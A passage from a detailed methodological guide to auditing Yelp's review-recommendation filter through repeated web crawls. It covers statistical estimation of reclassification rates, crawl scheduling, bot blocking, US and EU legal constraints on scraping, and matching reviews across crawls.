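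Search engines also have to estimate how often a web page changes from occasional visits. Cho (2001), in the Stanford thesis *Crawling the Web*, analysed the obvious method, which is to divide the number of detected changes by the number of visits. Suppose a crawler visits a page daily for ten days and finds it changed six times. The estimate is 0.6 changes a day, which is too low if the page sometimes changed twice between visits. More visits at the same spacing do not help, because the crawler keeps missing the same fraction of changes.

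Cho's correction uses the visits on which nothing had changed. If changes arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of no change between two visits is e^(−r), where r is the average number of changes per interval. For n visits with X detected changes, the corrected estimate is

r = −ln((n − X + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The 0.5s keep the formula from giving infinity when every visit finds a change. For the example page, the formula gives about 0.85 changes a day.

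This formula does not apply directly to reviews, because a review that changes class twice between crawls returns to its original class, and the crawler misses both changes. A web page that changes twice usually still differs from the earlier copy, so the crawler detects at least one change. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, the correct formula for reviews would be r = −½ ln(1 − 2p), where p is the share of intervals that start and end in different classes. On Yelp, the two directions differ about tenfold, so an auditor needs the full two-state model.

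Medical statisticians have used that model for decades, because patients also move between states and doctors see them only at visits. Statisticians call the resulting records panel data. Lawless and Nazeri Rad (2015), in *Estimation and Assessment of Markov Multistate Models with Intermittent Observations on Individuals*, credit the two-state formulas and the general fitting method to a 1985 paper by Kalbfleisch and Lawless.

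Maximum likelihood estimation uses every crawl and works with uneven gaps between them. For each pair of successive sightings, the auditor calculates the probability of the second class given the first and the time between them. For example, a review might be Recommended at first, Recommended a month later, and hidden two months after that. It contributes the probability that a Recommended review is Recommended one month later, times the probability that a Recommended review is hidden two months later. Multiplying these terms over all reviews gives the likelihood, and the R package msm searches for the values of u and d that maximize it. The package treats reviews as independent, so the auditor still needs to bootstrap by business to get confidence intervals.

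A model with constant rates can be extended to let them vary. *Acquisition and clearance dynamics of Campylobacter spp. in children* applies a two-state model to a gut infection and lets the daily chances of catching and clearing it vary with the child's age. An auditor could let the filter's rates vary with the age of a review in the same way. Lawless and Nazeri Rad recommend testing such extensions with a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the simpler and fuller models fit. Fitting one pair of rates to all of CHI and then a separate pair to each interval would show whether the filter moved reviews at a constant rate.

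A review that has just moved may be more likely to move again, which is harder to model. *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data* (Jackson, 2025) offers a method and software for rates that depend on the time since the last change. These rates are hard to estimate because the exact time of that change is unknown, and some stays begin and end between crawls, so the data miss them. Jackson, who maintains msm, warns that its users commonly fit models with more parameters than their data can support. A Yelp auditor with eight crawls, and fewer than 1,300 reviews that changed more than once, should add complications one at a time.

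### A rule for the interval

The right interval depends on how long the stays that the auditor wants to detect tend to last. Let m be their average length and w the time between crawls. If the lengths vary at random, as they do under constant rates, the share of stays that at least one crawl catches is

share caught = (m/w) × (1 − e^(−w/m))

A share of 90% gives w = 0.21m, so the auditor should crawl about five times during an average stay. Cho reaches the same figure for web pages, where five visits per change keep the error of the obvious estimate of the rate of change below 10%. To catch 90% of temporary hidings that last a month on average, the auditor has to crawl about every six days.

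Lawless and Nazeri Rad calculated how wider gaps between observations affect the estimated rates. In one of their cases, the average stay is the same length in both states and the study lasts four times that long. The last column below compares the confidence interval for the rate of leaving the starting state with the one continuous observation would give.

| Gap between visits, in average stays | Share of stays caught | Width of confidence interval |
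|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88% | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 79% | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 63% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 43% | about 12 times |

When reviews stay in one state for much less time than in the other, the shorter stays limit the precision of the estimate. Wide gaps between crawls matter far less if reviews change in only one direction. Even when the gap is twice the average stay, the interval around the estimated rate is only about 1.2 times as wide as it would be with continuous observation. An auditor studying permanent deletions can therefore crawl less often than one studying reviews that move back and forth, as long as the exact deletion dates don't matter.

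For Yelp, how often to crawl under this rule depends heavily on which reviews are being tracked. At the EYG rates, the average stay is more than 14 years in Not Recommended and about 156 years in Recommended, so most reviews never move and yearly crawls would be frequent enough. But the roughly one thousand CHI reviews that changed classification and changed back within eleven months must have much shorter stays, and nobody has measured how long those stays last.

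An auditor can measure short stays with a pilot. At CHI's rates, two months of daily crawls of 300 randomly chosen businesses would find around 120 changes, with only a handful of reviews changing classification and then changing back. If many more reviews changed back, CHI's crawls must have missed a lot of short stays, and the main audit would need more frequent crawls.

If there were only a handful, quarterly crawls of the full list would be enough to estimate the overall rates. Five such crawls plus the pilot would take about 1.1 million page loads for a list the size of CHI, compared with 1.7 million for a year of monthly crawls.

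The auditor should set the crawl dates in advance, because the panel methods assume that the timing of visits does not depend on unobserved changes. An auditor who starts a crawl on hearing that businesses are losing reviews will collect useful evidence about that wave of losses, but should leave that crawl out when estimating the normal rate.

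## Collecting the pages: blocking, load on the site, and the law

After choosing the businesses and crawl dates, the auditor needs software that can read more than a hundred thousand pages per crawl on a site that tries to block it. Blocking can leave gaps in the data that look like changes made by the filter. It also raises the question of whether the auditor has any right to collect the pages.

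### The order of a crawl

Amos and colleagues used Pyppeteer, a tool that lets a Python program control the Chromium browser. They ran the browser in headless mode, meaning without a visible window, to save computing resources. Each crawl went as follows:

1. The crawler took one ZIP code at a time and visited every listed business there.
2. It opened the business's page and went through all the pages of Recommended reviews.
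3. If it detected an inconsistency in a page, it tried that business again.
4. It then opened the Not Recommended section and repeated the process, collecting Not Recommended and Removed reviews.

Yelp blocks internet (IP) addresses that it suspects of crawling, so the team used a VPN, a service that passes a user's requests through its own servers. The crawler connected to a new VPN server whenever it received a block page, or after 100 page loads on one connection. A CHI crawl takes at least 131,000 page loads, so it must have used at least 1,300 connections.

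The paper doesn't define an inconsistency. A simple test is to compare the number of reviews collected for a business with the total that Yelp displays, and to retry if they differ by more than one or two.

The team saved Removed reviews only in the last two crawls of CHI and the last two of UDIS, so if a review vanished from CHI between the second and third crawls, they could not look for it among the Removed ones. A new audit should collect all three classes from the start and keep a copy of every page as it arrived, with the time and the site's response code. If the software turns out to have misread some pages, the auditor can then correct the error months later.

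### What blocking does to the data

Blocking is more likely to leave gaps in the data for businesses with many reviews, because they take more page loads. If each page load has a 0.1% chance of failing permanently, a business with two pages of reviews has a 0.2% chance of a gap, and one with 100 pages has a chance of almost 10%. These gaps can distort the sample, whereas random gaps would mostly just make it smaller.

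The crawler reads the Not Recommended pages last, so a visit that ends early loses mostly hidden reviews. Blocking rarely creates a false reclassification, but it tends to make the filter look steadier than it is. If Yelp moves a review to Not Recommended and then refuses to serve that page, the auditor finds the review in neither class and records it as missing instead of reclassified.

Reviews can also change position while the crawler is reading. With ten reviews to a page, a new review at the top pushes the tenth onto the second page, where the crawler collects it again. The auditor can remove these duplicates later. If Yelp hides a review on the first page after the crawler has left it, the eleventh review moves up to that page and the crawler misses it. If Yelp restores a review while the crawler is between the two sections, the crawler finds it in neither. Such misses should be rare,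 since an average CHI business has about 23 pages, which the crawler reads in less than half a minute at one page a second.

Changing VPN servers can also change the crawler's apparent location. If Yelp orders or translates reviews according to where the visitor seems to be, two crawls could differ even if the filter's decisions had not changed. Translation would be the bigger problem, because the team recognised reviews by their text. Crawling from one location avoids this.

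The hardest case to detect is a page that loads normally but shows different content to suspected bots. Amos and colleagues raised this possibility and checked some reviews by hand because of it.

### How far crawlers see what people see

In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) loaded the homepages of 10,000 popular websites with four browser set-ups. Three were refused on about 7% of sites, while the fourth, Chromium in headless mode, was refused on 15%. Amos and colleagues had used headless mode for their Yelp crawls.

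The researchers attributed the blocking to bot detection at 82% of the blocked sites and to causes such as geographic restrictions or faulty servers at the rest. Blocking varied little with a site's popularity and much more with the company that delivers its pages. Among sites on Cloudflare, 37% refused at least one set-up, compared with 26% on Akamai and 5% on Google. Of the 110 Akamai sites that refused, 103 gave no sign that bot detection was the reason. Carelessly written software might record such an error page as a business with no reviews.

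Few researchers report whether their crawlers were blocked. Gundelach and colleagues surveyed 81 papers based on web crawls from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% never discussed blocking and only 5% gave a rate. Amos and colleagues mention block pages but not how many they received. A Yelp auditor should publish the share of page loads that ended in a block, broken down by crawl, class of review and size of business.

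Tests on homepages may underestimate how often a crawler will be blocked during a review audit, which loads almost entirely pages beyond the homepage. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, sent several crawlers to 2,000 popular sites and had them follow links. Sites blocked all the crawlers at similar rates on the first page, but blocked ordinary automated browsers more often on later pages.

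Sakib and colleagues also compared the crawlers with 26 people who browsed some of the same sites, counting the tracking companies each encountered. On the same pages, conventional crawlers found 58% to 68% of the companies the people encountered. Crawlers steered by a language model found 82% to 87%, but about half of the companies they recorded did not appear in the people's visits.

Those figures do not apply to Yelp, because many trackers load only after a visitor accepts cookies, while a review is part of the page. But a review crawler could make both kinds of error, so the auditor should check that the data contains all the reviews a person can see and no others.

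Blocking has probably become more common since the Yelp crawls of 2020 and 2021. Gundelach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 2.9% of 10,000 popular sites blocked headless Chromium, compared with 15% in 2026, although the methods differed. Companies that sell bot detection now advertise tools against AI scrapers, which also stop researchers who use similar software. Gundelach and colleagues did not measure how much of the blocking these tools caused. An auditor in 2026 cannot assume that a method that worked in 2021 still returns complete pages.

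### What a check of 50 reviews can rule out

Amos and colleagues picked 50 businesses at random, chose a random position in each one's list of reviews, and looked up the review at that position by hand. The dataset contained 49 of the 50 reviews. A customer had posted the other after the crawl ended, so the crawl missed none of the sampled reviews it could have collected.

That result is evidence against large errors, but it doesn't rule out small ones. If a share e of all reviews were missing, the chance of finding 49 out of 49 would be (1 − e)^49. This falls to 5% when e is 5.9%, so the check is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, well above the 0.87% of CHI reviews that changed class in eleven months. An auditor can use the same calculation to find how many checks a tighter limit would need.

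| Reviews checked, none missing | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Work at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 5.9% | under 2 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 hours |
| 350 | 0.85% | 12 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

Missing reviews distort the reclassification rate only if they change class at a different rate from the rest. For example, if 6% of reviews were missing and 10% of those had changed class, the true rate would be about 1.4% instead of the estimated 0.87%.

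The check is weakest for hidden reviews. Amos and colleagues do not report how many of the 49 reviews were Not Recommended. If the sample had the same proportion as the datasets, there would have been about six, and six successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. Choosing the business before the review also gives little weight to businesses with hundreds of pages, where gaps are most likely. A better check would draw half its reviews from the Not Recommended pages, sample large businesses more heavily, and compare each review's class as well as its text. This would take twelve hours of work per crawl, which is little compared with the work of collecting a million reviews.

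The team also checked attrition, the share of reviews seen in one crawl that are missing from another. It never exceeded 11%, even for crawls many months apart. A sudden jump would have revealed a bad crawl, but comparing crawls cannot detect a page that Yelp withholds from crawlers every time.

### Load on the site and reviewers' privacy

Amos and colleagues ran at most six crawling threads (parallel browser sessions), deliberately slowed them down, and kept the number of pages to a minimum. They don't report how many requests they made per second, though 90% of the papers that Gundelach and colleagues surveyed don't mention request rates at all. Six threads that each load a page every three seconds would make two requests a second and finish a CHI crawl in about 18 hours. Publishing the request rate would let the site and other researchers judge the burden.

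Privacy is harder to deal with because the reviewers never agreed to be in a dataset, even though their reviews were public. Amos and colleagues treat names, locations and review text as sensitive. Text is sensitive because anyone who searches for a distinctive sentence may find the review and the reviewer's name. The team therefore pseudonymised the standard release.

Pseudonyms do not make the data anonymous. If the release keeps each review's business, date and rating, as its description implies, someone could often find the matching review on Yelp. A series of crawls also preserves reviews that their authors later deleted. An auditor can reduce this risk by replacing the text with a code computed from it and a secret key. Identical texts still get identical codes, so the auditor can still find exact matches, but nobody can recompute the codes without the key. The auditor should destroy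 the saved pages once they are no longer needed for the analysis.

### US computer-misuse law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law. It covers people who access a computer "without authorization" or "exceed authorized access". A company that sues under it must show at least $5,000 in damages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A slow crawl is unlikely to do that much harm to Yelp's servers, but Yelp could also count the cost of responding to the access toward the $5,000.

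The Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorised access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. So an auditor who reads a public page does not break this part of the law merely because Yelp dislikes the audit.

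The closest case to a Yelp crawl is *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ, a data analytics company, collected public LinkedIn profiles and sued to keep its access after LinkedIn sent a letter ordering it to stop. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in hiQ's favour for a second time. The judges reasoned that "without authorization" may not apply when a site open to everyone refuses a particular person or bot. Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court’s Van Buren Decision* (2022) notes that this reasoning covered scraping after LinkedIn had revoked and blocked hiQ's access, which is roughly the position of an auditor who has received a block page.

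In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the court ruled only on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. It did not finally decide whether scraping public data breaks the CFAA, though lawyers, including Ropes & Gray, often summarise the case as holding that it does not. According to the court's own summary on Justia, hiQ needed only to raise "serious questions" about the law because it would probably have gone out of business without the data. A university team could seldom say the same, so it might have to show that it was likely to win.

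The ruling also concerns public pages. Farella Braun + Martel's *hiQ's Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed* points out that a scraper could still be liable for collecting pages that need a password. It is therefore important to find out whether Yelp requires a login to view its Not Recommended pages, because *hiQ* offers much less protection if it does.

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser has an assistant that can act on websites for its user, under the CFAA. A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she stressed that Perplexity had continued after a letter telling it to stop, and she ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Such an order would ruin an audit built on repeated crawls, because the auditor could not go back and collect last year's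 classifications again.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the court concluded Perplexity itself had not "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the law. But an audit team that runs its own crawler cannot easily make that argument, and the same court had found in *hiQ* that scraping LinkedIn did involve accessing its servers.

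Companies can also sue scrapers under US copyright law, which restricts bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Google brought such a claim against SerpApi, a vendor that also sells Yelp reviews. A federal judge in California dismissed the claim because Google had not plausibly shown that its anti-scraping system operated with the authority of the content's owners, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Yelp might face a similar difficulty, since its reviewers write the reviews. The dismissal may not be final, judging by the headline.

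### Yelp's terms and the law of contract

Breach of contract is the more likely ground for a claim. Yelp's terms dated 1 October 2025 forbid using any robot or other automated means to "access, retrieve, copy, scrape, or index any portion of the Service" unless Yelp expressly permits it. The wording comes from *Prohibition on Automated Scraping of Service* (2026) by ConductAtlas, which archives company terms and found similar clauses for 102 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

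Two other clauses could affect an audit. According to ConductAtlas, users may not "record, process, or mine information about Users", which seems to cover a dataset of reviewers' names and friend counts. Anyone Yelp has banned may not use the site at all, so a team that has lost an account would have trouble arguing that it could continue without one.

A scraper that wins on the CFAA can still face a contract claim. Proskauer reports that the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms against scraping, although it did not decide the whole case for either side.

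US courts enforce a website's terms more readily against someone who clicked to agree to them, for example when opening an account, than against someone who only visited the site. Crawling Yelp without an account therefore reduces the risk of being bound by its terms, but a researcher who read the terms while planning the audit can hardly claim not to have known about them.

Yelp also publishes instructions for crawlers in a file called robots.txt. In an undated copy of the file, which may differ from the current one, Yelp permits 20 named crawlers, mostly from search engines, and bars all others from the entire site. It invites anyone who wants to crawl the site to get in touch. Ignoring a robots.txt file makes it harder to argue that the site had not objected, though the file is not a law.

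In discussing ethics, Amos and colleagues cover privacy and server load but not Yelp's terms. One of the four worked at the Federal Trade Commission, but the paper states that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's views, so another team cannot treat that person's job there as the agency's approval of the method.

### Data protection and access under European law

The United States has no general federal privacy law that covers this kind of research. California's privacy law applies mainly to businesses and exempts much publicly available information.

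The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It applies to a research team based in the EU even if every reviewer is American, but a US team that follows only US businesses will mostly fall outside it. Information about a person remains personal data even if it is public or pseudonymised. The team needs a legal basis for collecting it and should collect no more than the research requires. Reviews of doctors and clinics need particular care because they may reveal the reviewer's own health. The GDPR relaxes some duties for research, such as the duty to notify every reviewer, if that would take disproportionate effort.

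In the EU, Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires very large online platforms to give qualifying researchers access, without undue delay, to data that is publicly accessible on their sites. A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it.

The researchers may work for a university or a non-profit. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, request only the data they need and keep it secure. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU. Those risks include harm to consumer protection, so an audit of a review filter could qualify.

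The Commission's first list of very large platforms, from April 2023, includes several that publish reviews: Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping, Apple's App Store, Amazon, Booking.com, AliExpress and Zalando. Yelp and Tripadvisor are not on it. The Commission has since extended the list, so anyone planning an audit will need the current version.

For the platforms it covers, Article 40(12) can matter more than their terms. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly because X obstructed researchers' access to public data, including through terms that forbade scraping.

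The right does not cover reviews that a platform has taken down, because they are no longer publicly accessible. Researchers who want those reviews need to use Article 40(4), which lets vetted researchers request non-public data through a national regulator. The detailed rules for those requests took effect in October 2025.

Very large platforms must also pay for an annual independent compliance audit, but these audits are a poor substitute for outside research. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods with little technical depth. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, which capture only the moment of inspection, as a single crawl does.

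### Working around a block or asking permission

The main argument for working around a block is that an audit should be independent of the company it examines. Yelp has a commercial interest in the findings, and if it can refuse access, it can choose who audits it. Asking permission first also alerts Yelp to the audit. The pages are open to any visitor, and a throttled crawl puts little load on the company's servers. Without the VPN, the Princeton team might not have been able to show how often Yelp reclassifies reviews.

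For most teams, the arguments against changing servers to get around a block are stronger. Someone who does this after seeing a block page has probably understood that the site was refusing access, which would look worse in court than a slow crawl from a single address. The team could face a contract claim, a ban or an order to delete its data. Changing servers also adds errors, because the crawler's apparent location keeps changing and its requests look more suspicious. Sites that see more evasion may tighten their defences against later researchers.

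The team would be wise to ask Yelp for written permission before the first crawl, and to insist on the freedom to publish any findings. However, Yelp could then recognise the approved crawler and show it different pages. Checking some reviews by hand from ordinary home connections would help detect this, provided Yelp does not know in advance which reviews the team will check.

Yelp can grant permission more easily if the audit is small. A crawl of 300 businesses needs about 6,800 page loads, or 19 hours at one page every ten seconds. Even a crawl this small would break Yelp's terms without permission. If the site starts blocking the crawl, the auditor should stop, record what is missing and contact Yelp.

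If Yelp refuses, the auditor can recruit volunteers to collect the pages. For *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2017), Bodo, Helberger and colleagues built a browser plugin that recorded what approved websites showed to consenting volunteers. At ten seconds a page, 26 volunteers could divide the 6,800 Yelp pages between them and finish in about 45 minutes each. This avoids most of the trouble with blocking, though Yelp could still object to the recording.

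The Internet Archive may also have old copies of Yelp pages, and its crawlers are among the 20 that the undated robots.txt file permits. The copies will be from irregular dates and may not include hidden reviews, but using them puts no load on Yelp.

No US law obliges Yelp to grant access. A team that wants to crawl the site after Yelp refuses should get legal advice before the first crawl, because a dispute could end the series before the team has enough crawls for an estimate.

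## Matching reviews across crawls and removing false changes

The auditor has to match each review in one crawl to the same review in the next. A wrong match can hide a real reclassification or create a false one. Fewer than 1% of CHI reviews changed class, so even rare matching errors could account for a large share of the observed changes.

Yelp's pages had no permanent identifier that Amos and colleagues at Princeton could use to track each review. They could not rely on author identifiers either, because Yelp used one set for Recommended reviews and another for Not Recommended and Removed ones. A review that changed class therefore seemed to change author too. Earlier researchers had found a single identifier for each author, and Amos and colleagues suspect that Yelp had since redesigned the site.

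### Matching by text

The team matched reviews by their text instead, using three rules:

1. If two entries in one crawl agree in every field, including text, author and date, keep one copy. The crawler has probably collected the same review twice, or the author has posted it twice by accident.
2. If two entries in one crawl have the same text but differ in some other field, discard every review with that text.
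3. Treat all remaining reviews with the same text as one review.

Suppose two customers of the same restaurant both write "Great tacos, will be back". If that text appears on the Not Recommended page a month later, it could be either customer's review, so the auditor drops both reviews.

The team dropped 0.04% of reviews this way in both CHI and UDIS. Even if all the dropped CHI reviews had changed class, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.87% to about 0.91%. The dropped reviews may include a higher proportion of fakes than the rest, because pasting the same text repeatedly is an easy way to produce reviews. Amos and colleagues mention an earlier study of Amazon that used duplicates as its examples of obvious fakes.

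Matching by text works well on Yelp because reviews there tend to be long. In its report for 2020, Yelp cites research by Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, who found that the average Yelp review had nearly 600 characters. On Google, 45% of reviews had fewer than 100 characters, and nearly half of those had no text. Anyone auditing Google's filter would need another way to match the reviews without text, which are about a fifth of the total.

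The published rules do not require matched reviews to be about the same business. Suppose Yelp hides a spammer's review of one restaurant in March, the spammer deletes it, and the same text appears in April as a Recommended review of another restaurant. The auditor would count a reclassification that never happened. A customer who deletes a hidden review and posts the same words again creates a similar false change. Requiring the same business and posting date, which the crawler already records, prevents both errors.

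Matching by text also shows when two author identifiers belong to the same person, because a review that changes class appears with the same text under both. This works only for authors with at least one reclassified review, so the number of authors in CHI is known only to be between 404,706 and 520,195. The team considered linking the remaining authors through profile details but found too many false matches.

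### Edited reviews

If a reviewer changes a single word, the texts no longer match. The auditor then records one lost review and one new review, and misses any reclassification in that interval. For example, suppose a crawler finds a Recommended review on 5 March, its author corrects a typo on 10 March, and Yelp hides the review on 20 March. When the crawler finds the corrected text on the Not Recommended page in April, the rules count it as a new review, not a reclassified one.

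A version of Yelp's content guidelines in a US Supreme Court filing lets users edit a review within 30 days of posting it. If Yelp enforces that limit, an edit can prevent a match only for reviews posted in the 30 days before a crawl. These are a small share of all reviews, but they are more likely to change class. Edits therefore probably make the filter look steadier than it is, especially for new reviews. Amos and colleagues left edits and deletions to future work.

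An auditor can recover many edited reviews by comparing the unmatched reviews at each business. If a lost review and a new one have the same display name and share, say, 80% of their words, they are probably the same review. Matching by name caused too many false matches across the whole dataset, but a single business has few candidates. The auditor should still report these matches separately, since they depend on a judgement about how similar two reviews must be.

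### How bad matching can create a finding

Matching errors do the most harm when they affect one group more than another. Pitenin audited AI restaurant recommendations in Bali to find out whether assistants were more likely to recommend venues in Foursquare's open directory. This required matching the names in the assistants' answers to a list of venues.

In an early analysis, the odds of a recommendation were 70% higher for venues in the directory (odds ratio 1.70). After Pitenin corrected the name-matching, the odds ratio was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.13. The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the apparent advantage had disappeared even though the assistants' answers were the same.

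The original software made more mistakes with venues missing from Foursquare, which could produce the result. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 venues in the directory and 100 outside it, and assistants recommend 20 of each. If the software recognises 19 of the recommended venues in the directory but only 12 of those outside it, the odds ratio is (19/81) / (12/88), or about 1.7, instead of 1.

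Pitenin's method of collecting venues produced another false result, in which venues with listed opening hours seemed much less likely to be recommended (odds ratio 0.54). Pitenin had added 70 venues because an assistant had named them, and the lookup for those venues did not retrieve opening hours. Norly, which funded and ran the audit, sells AI-visibility tools, but Pitenin reported both errors and the null result for Foursquare.

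A Yelp audit could go wrong in the same way. If the Not Recommended page displayed line breaks or accented letters differently, exact matching would fail for the reviews that had changed class. Before matching, the auditor should convert all texts to the same spacing, letter case and character codes.

The auditor should then check some matches by hand. Pitenin checked 100, deliberately including many doubtful ones, and estimated that 98% to 99% of all matches were correct. A random sample of 100 matches from CHI would include only about one review that had changed class, so a Yelp auditor should draw at least half the sample from reviews that seem to have changed class or vanished.

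### The 85,000 reviews in two classes at once

In the third CHI crawl, CHI-3, about 85,000 reviews appeared on both the Recommended and Not Recommended pages. They were Recommended in the crawls before and after.

A crawler can collect the same review in both classes if Yelp hides it after the crawler has read the Recommended pages but before it reaches the Not Recommended pages. At CHI's usual rate of change, though, this should have happened less than once in all eight crawls.

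The team kept the Recommended copy of each of the 85,000 reviews and discarded the other copy. If it had counted these reviews as hidden in CHI-3, each would have been a there-and-back change. The number of such changes would have risen from 1,079 to around 86,000, and the share of CHI reviews that changed class at least once would have risen from 0.87% to about 7%. If the team had treated the texts as ambiguous, it would have discarded 6% of the dataset.

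The episode coincided with what Amos and colleagues call a major update to Yelp's software. Yelp announced the update in February 2021 and aimed it at review exchange groups, whose members trade reviews. In a blog post about the software that year, Yelp said it monitored such groups and ran sting operations, according to Search Engine Journal's *How Yelp Removes Fake Reviews & Fake Business Pages*.

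The team's two papers differ on which crawl was affected. In the longer version, the double listings are in CHI-3, with normal listings in CHI-2 and CHI-4. The shorter version first gives the same account, but its next sentence lists the reviews as Recommended in CHI-3, Not Recommended in CHI-4 and Recommended again in CHI-5. The crawl numbers in that sentence are probably one too high. The difference matters because CHI's crawls were almost seven weeks apart on average, and the timing is the main evidence linking the episode to the update.

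Three observations suggest a fault in Yelp's pages. First, a Recommended review counts towards the star rating and a Not Recommended one does not, so the filter should not be able to put a review in both classes. Second, the reviews were all Recommended at the next crawl, whereas a successful purge of traded reviews would have left many of them hidden. Third, the number is implausibly large for such a purge. A typical CHI crawl found about 145,000 hidden reviews, so the update would have increased that number by more than half and then reversed the whole increase within weeks.

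But Yelp may really have hidden the reviews for a short time. Its software re-evaluates reviews about once a day, so a faulty update could have hidden tens of thousands of them before engineers corrected it. If Yelp's servers were still sending saved copies of the old Recommended pages, a crawler would have found the reviews in both places.

Yelp also seems to have moved many reviews at once before. Search Engine Land looked at 696 monitored business profiles around the wave of losses in late 2018 and found that 187 had lost reviews, including 46 that had lost at least a fifth of their reviews. But those reviews left the Recommended pages, and the article does not mention any double listings.

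A page fault seems the more likely explanation, and keeping the Recommended copy was a reasonable choice. The 85,000 reviews were Recommended both before and after CHI-3, so treating their class in CHI-3 as unknown would give the same count. But if Yelp did hide them, the published number of there-and-back changes is far too low. An auditor should publish the rate under both assumptions.

Checking whether the changes cluster by reviewer or by business could help settle the question. Yelp mostly reclassifies a reviewer's reviews together, so a filter decision should have affected several reviews by the same person at different businesses. A page fault would be more likely to affect reviews by many unrelated people at the same business. Anyone who requests the data from Amos, Maio and Mittal to run this test should ask whether it includes the discarded copies.

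The other test uses the review total that Yelp displays for each business. Suppose a crawl finds 200 reviews on a business's Recommended pages, 15 of which are also on its Not Recommended page. If the displayed total is 200, Yelp still counted the 15 as Recommended, and if it is 185, Yelp had hidden them. The team's list of collected fields does not include this total or the displayed star rating, so a new audit should save both.

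### A check for misread classes

The crawler could also have recorded the wrong class for some reviews. If these errors were independent of each other, CHI's eight crawls put an upper limit on how often they happened.

Suppose a review is Recommended throughout, but the crawler records it as hidden once. If the error is in one of the six middle crawls, it looks like a there-and-back change. If it is in the first or last crawl, it looks like a single change. CHI has 1,079 reviews with exactly two changes, out of about 1.395 million reviews. Even if all 1,079 were errors, the error rate per observation would be only

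1,079 / (1,395,000 × 6) ≈ 0.013%

At that rate, the first and last crawls together would produce about 360 false single changes, or about 390 after allowing for reviews that were absent from some crawls. The team found 10,526 single changes, so independent misreadings can explain less than 4% of them.

The true error rate is probably lower still, because many of the there-and-back changes look real. Of the 1,079 reviews that changed and then changed back, 706 started as Recommended and 373 as Not Recommended. Reviews that stayed Recommended outnumber those that stayed Not Recommended by more than eight to one. If all 706 changes were errors and the crawler misread both classes equally often, we would expect only about 85 errors among the Not Recommended reviews. For all 373 to be errors, the crawler would have to misread Not Recommended reviews more than four times as often as Recommended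 ones.

An auditor with the full data can also check how long each review stayed in the other class. At an error rate of 0.013%, CHI should contain no reviews that the crawler misread twice in a row. Independent errors are therefore very unlikely to explain a Recommended review that was hidden for two or more consecutive crawls and then came back.

This check does not work for errors that affect many reviews at once, as the CHI-3 fault may have done. If a fault in CHI-8 had put 85,000 Recommended reviews only on the Not Recommended page, they would have looked like one-way changes, because there was no later crawl to show them returning. The check can also miss false matches, because a wrongly matched review may never seem to change back.

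To catch these errors, the auditor can wait a few days after the last crawl and then revisit 200 randomly chosen reviews that seem to have changed class. If all 200 are still in their new class, the share of false changes is probably below 1.5%. This is much more efficient than checking 200 reviews chosen from the whole dataset, because only about two of those would have changed class. If some of the 200 have moved back, the auditor should check the saved pages to see whether the crawler misread the pages or Yelp moved the reviews twice.

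EYG has no middle crawls, so its 5,815 changes cannot be checked this way. If the 2020 crawl misread classes no more often than the CHI crawls did, its errors would account for at most about nine of those changes. There is no similar limit for the 2012 crawl, which another team ran with different software.

### Reviews that go missing

Attrition is a larger source of uncertainty. Amos and colleagues report attrition of at most 4.5% between adjacent crawls and 11% between any two, in both CHI and UDIS. These limits count new reviews as well as lost ones, so the losses alone could have been much smaller.

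In CHI, 4.5% of a crawl is about 59,000 reviews. The average interval between crawls had only about 1,900 changes of class.

The usual turnover was probably well below 4.5%. If all the CHI reviews had appeared in all eight crawls, the team would have had 11.2 million observations instead of 10.5 million. If reviews arrive and disappear at a steady rate, each arrival or loss accounts for four missing observations on average. That comes to about 24,000 arrivals and losses per interval, or 1.9% of a crawl, which is still about 13 times the number of class changes.

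Missing reviews can distort the measured rate of change because the auditor does not know what happened to them. Suppose 1% of reviews disappear between two crawls, and Yelp moved a fifth of them to Not Recommended pages that the crawler failed to load. The true rate of change for that interval would be about 0.34%, more than twice the observed 0.14%.

The auditor can sort many of the missing reviews by probable cause:

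- If all of a business's reviews are gone, the page has probably closed or failed to load.
- If a review is in the Removed section, Yelp has taken it down.
- If a very similar text has appeared at the same business, the author has probably edited the review.
- If a review comes back in the next crawl in the same class, the crawler probably missed it.

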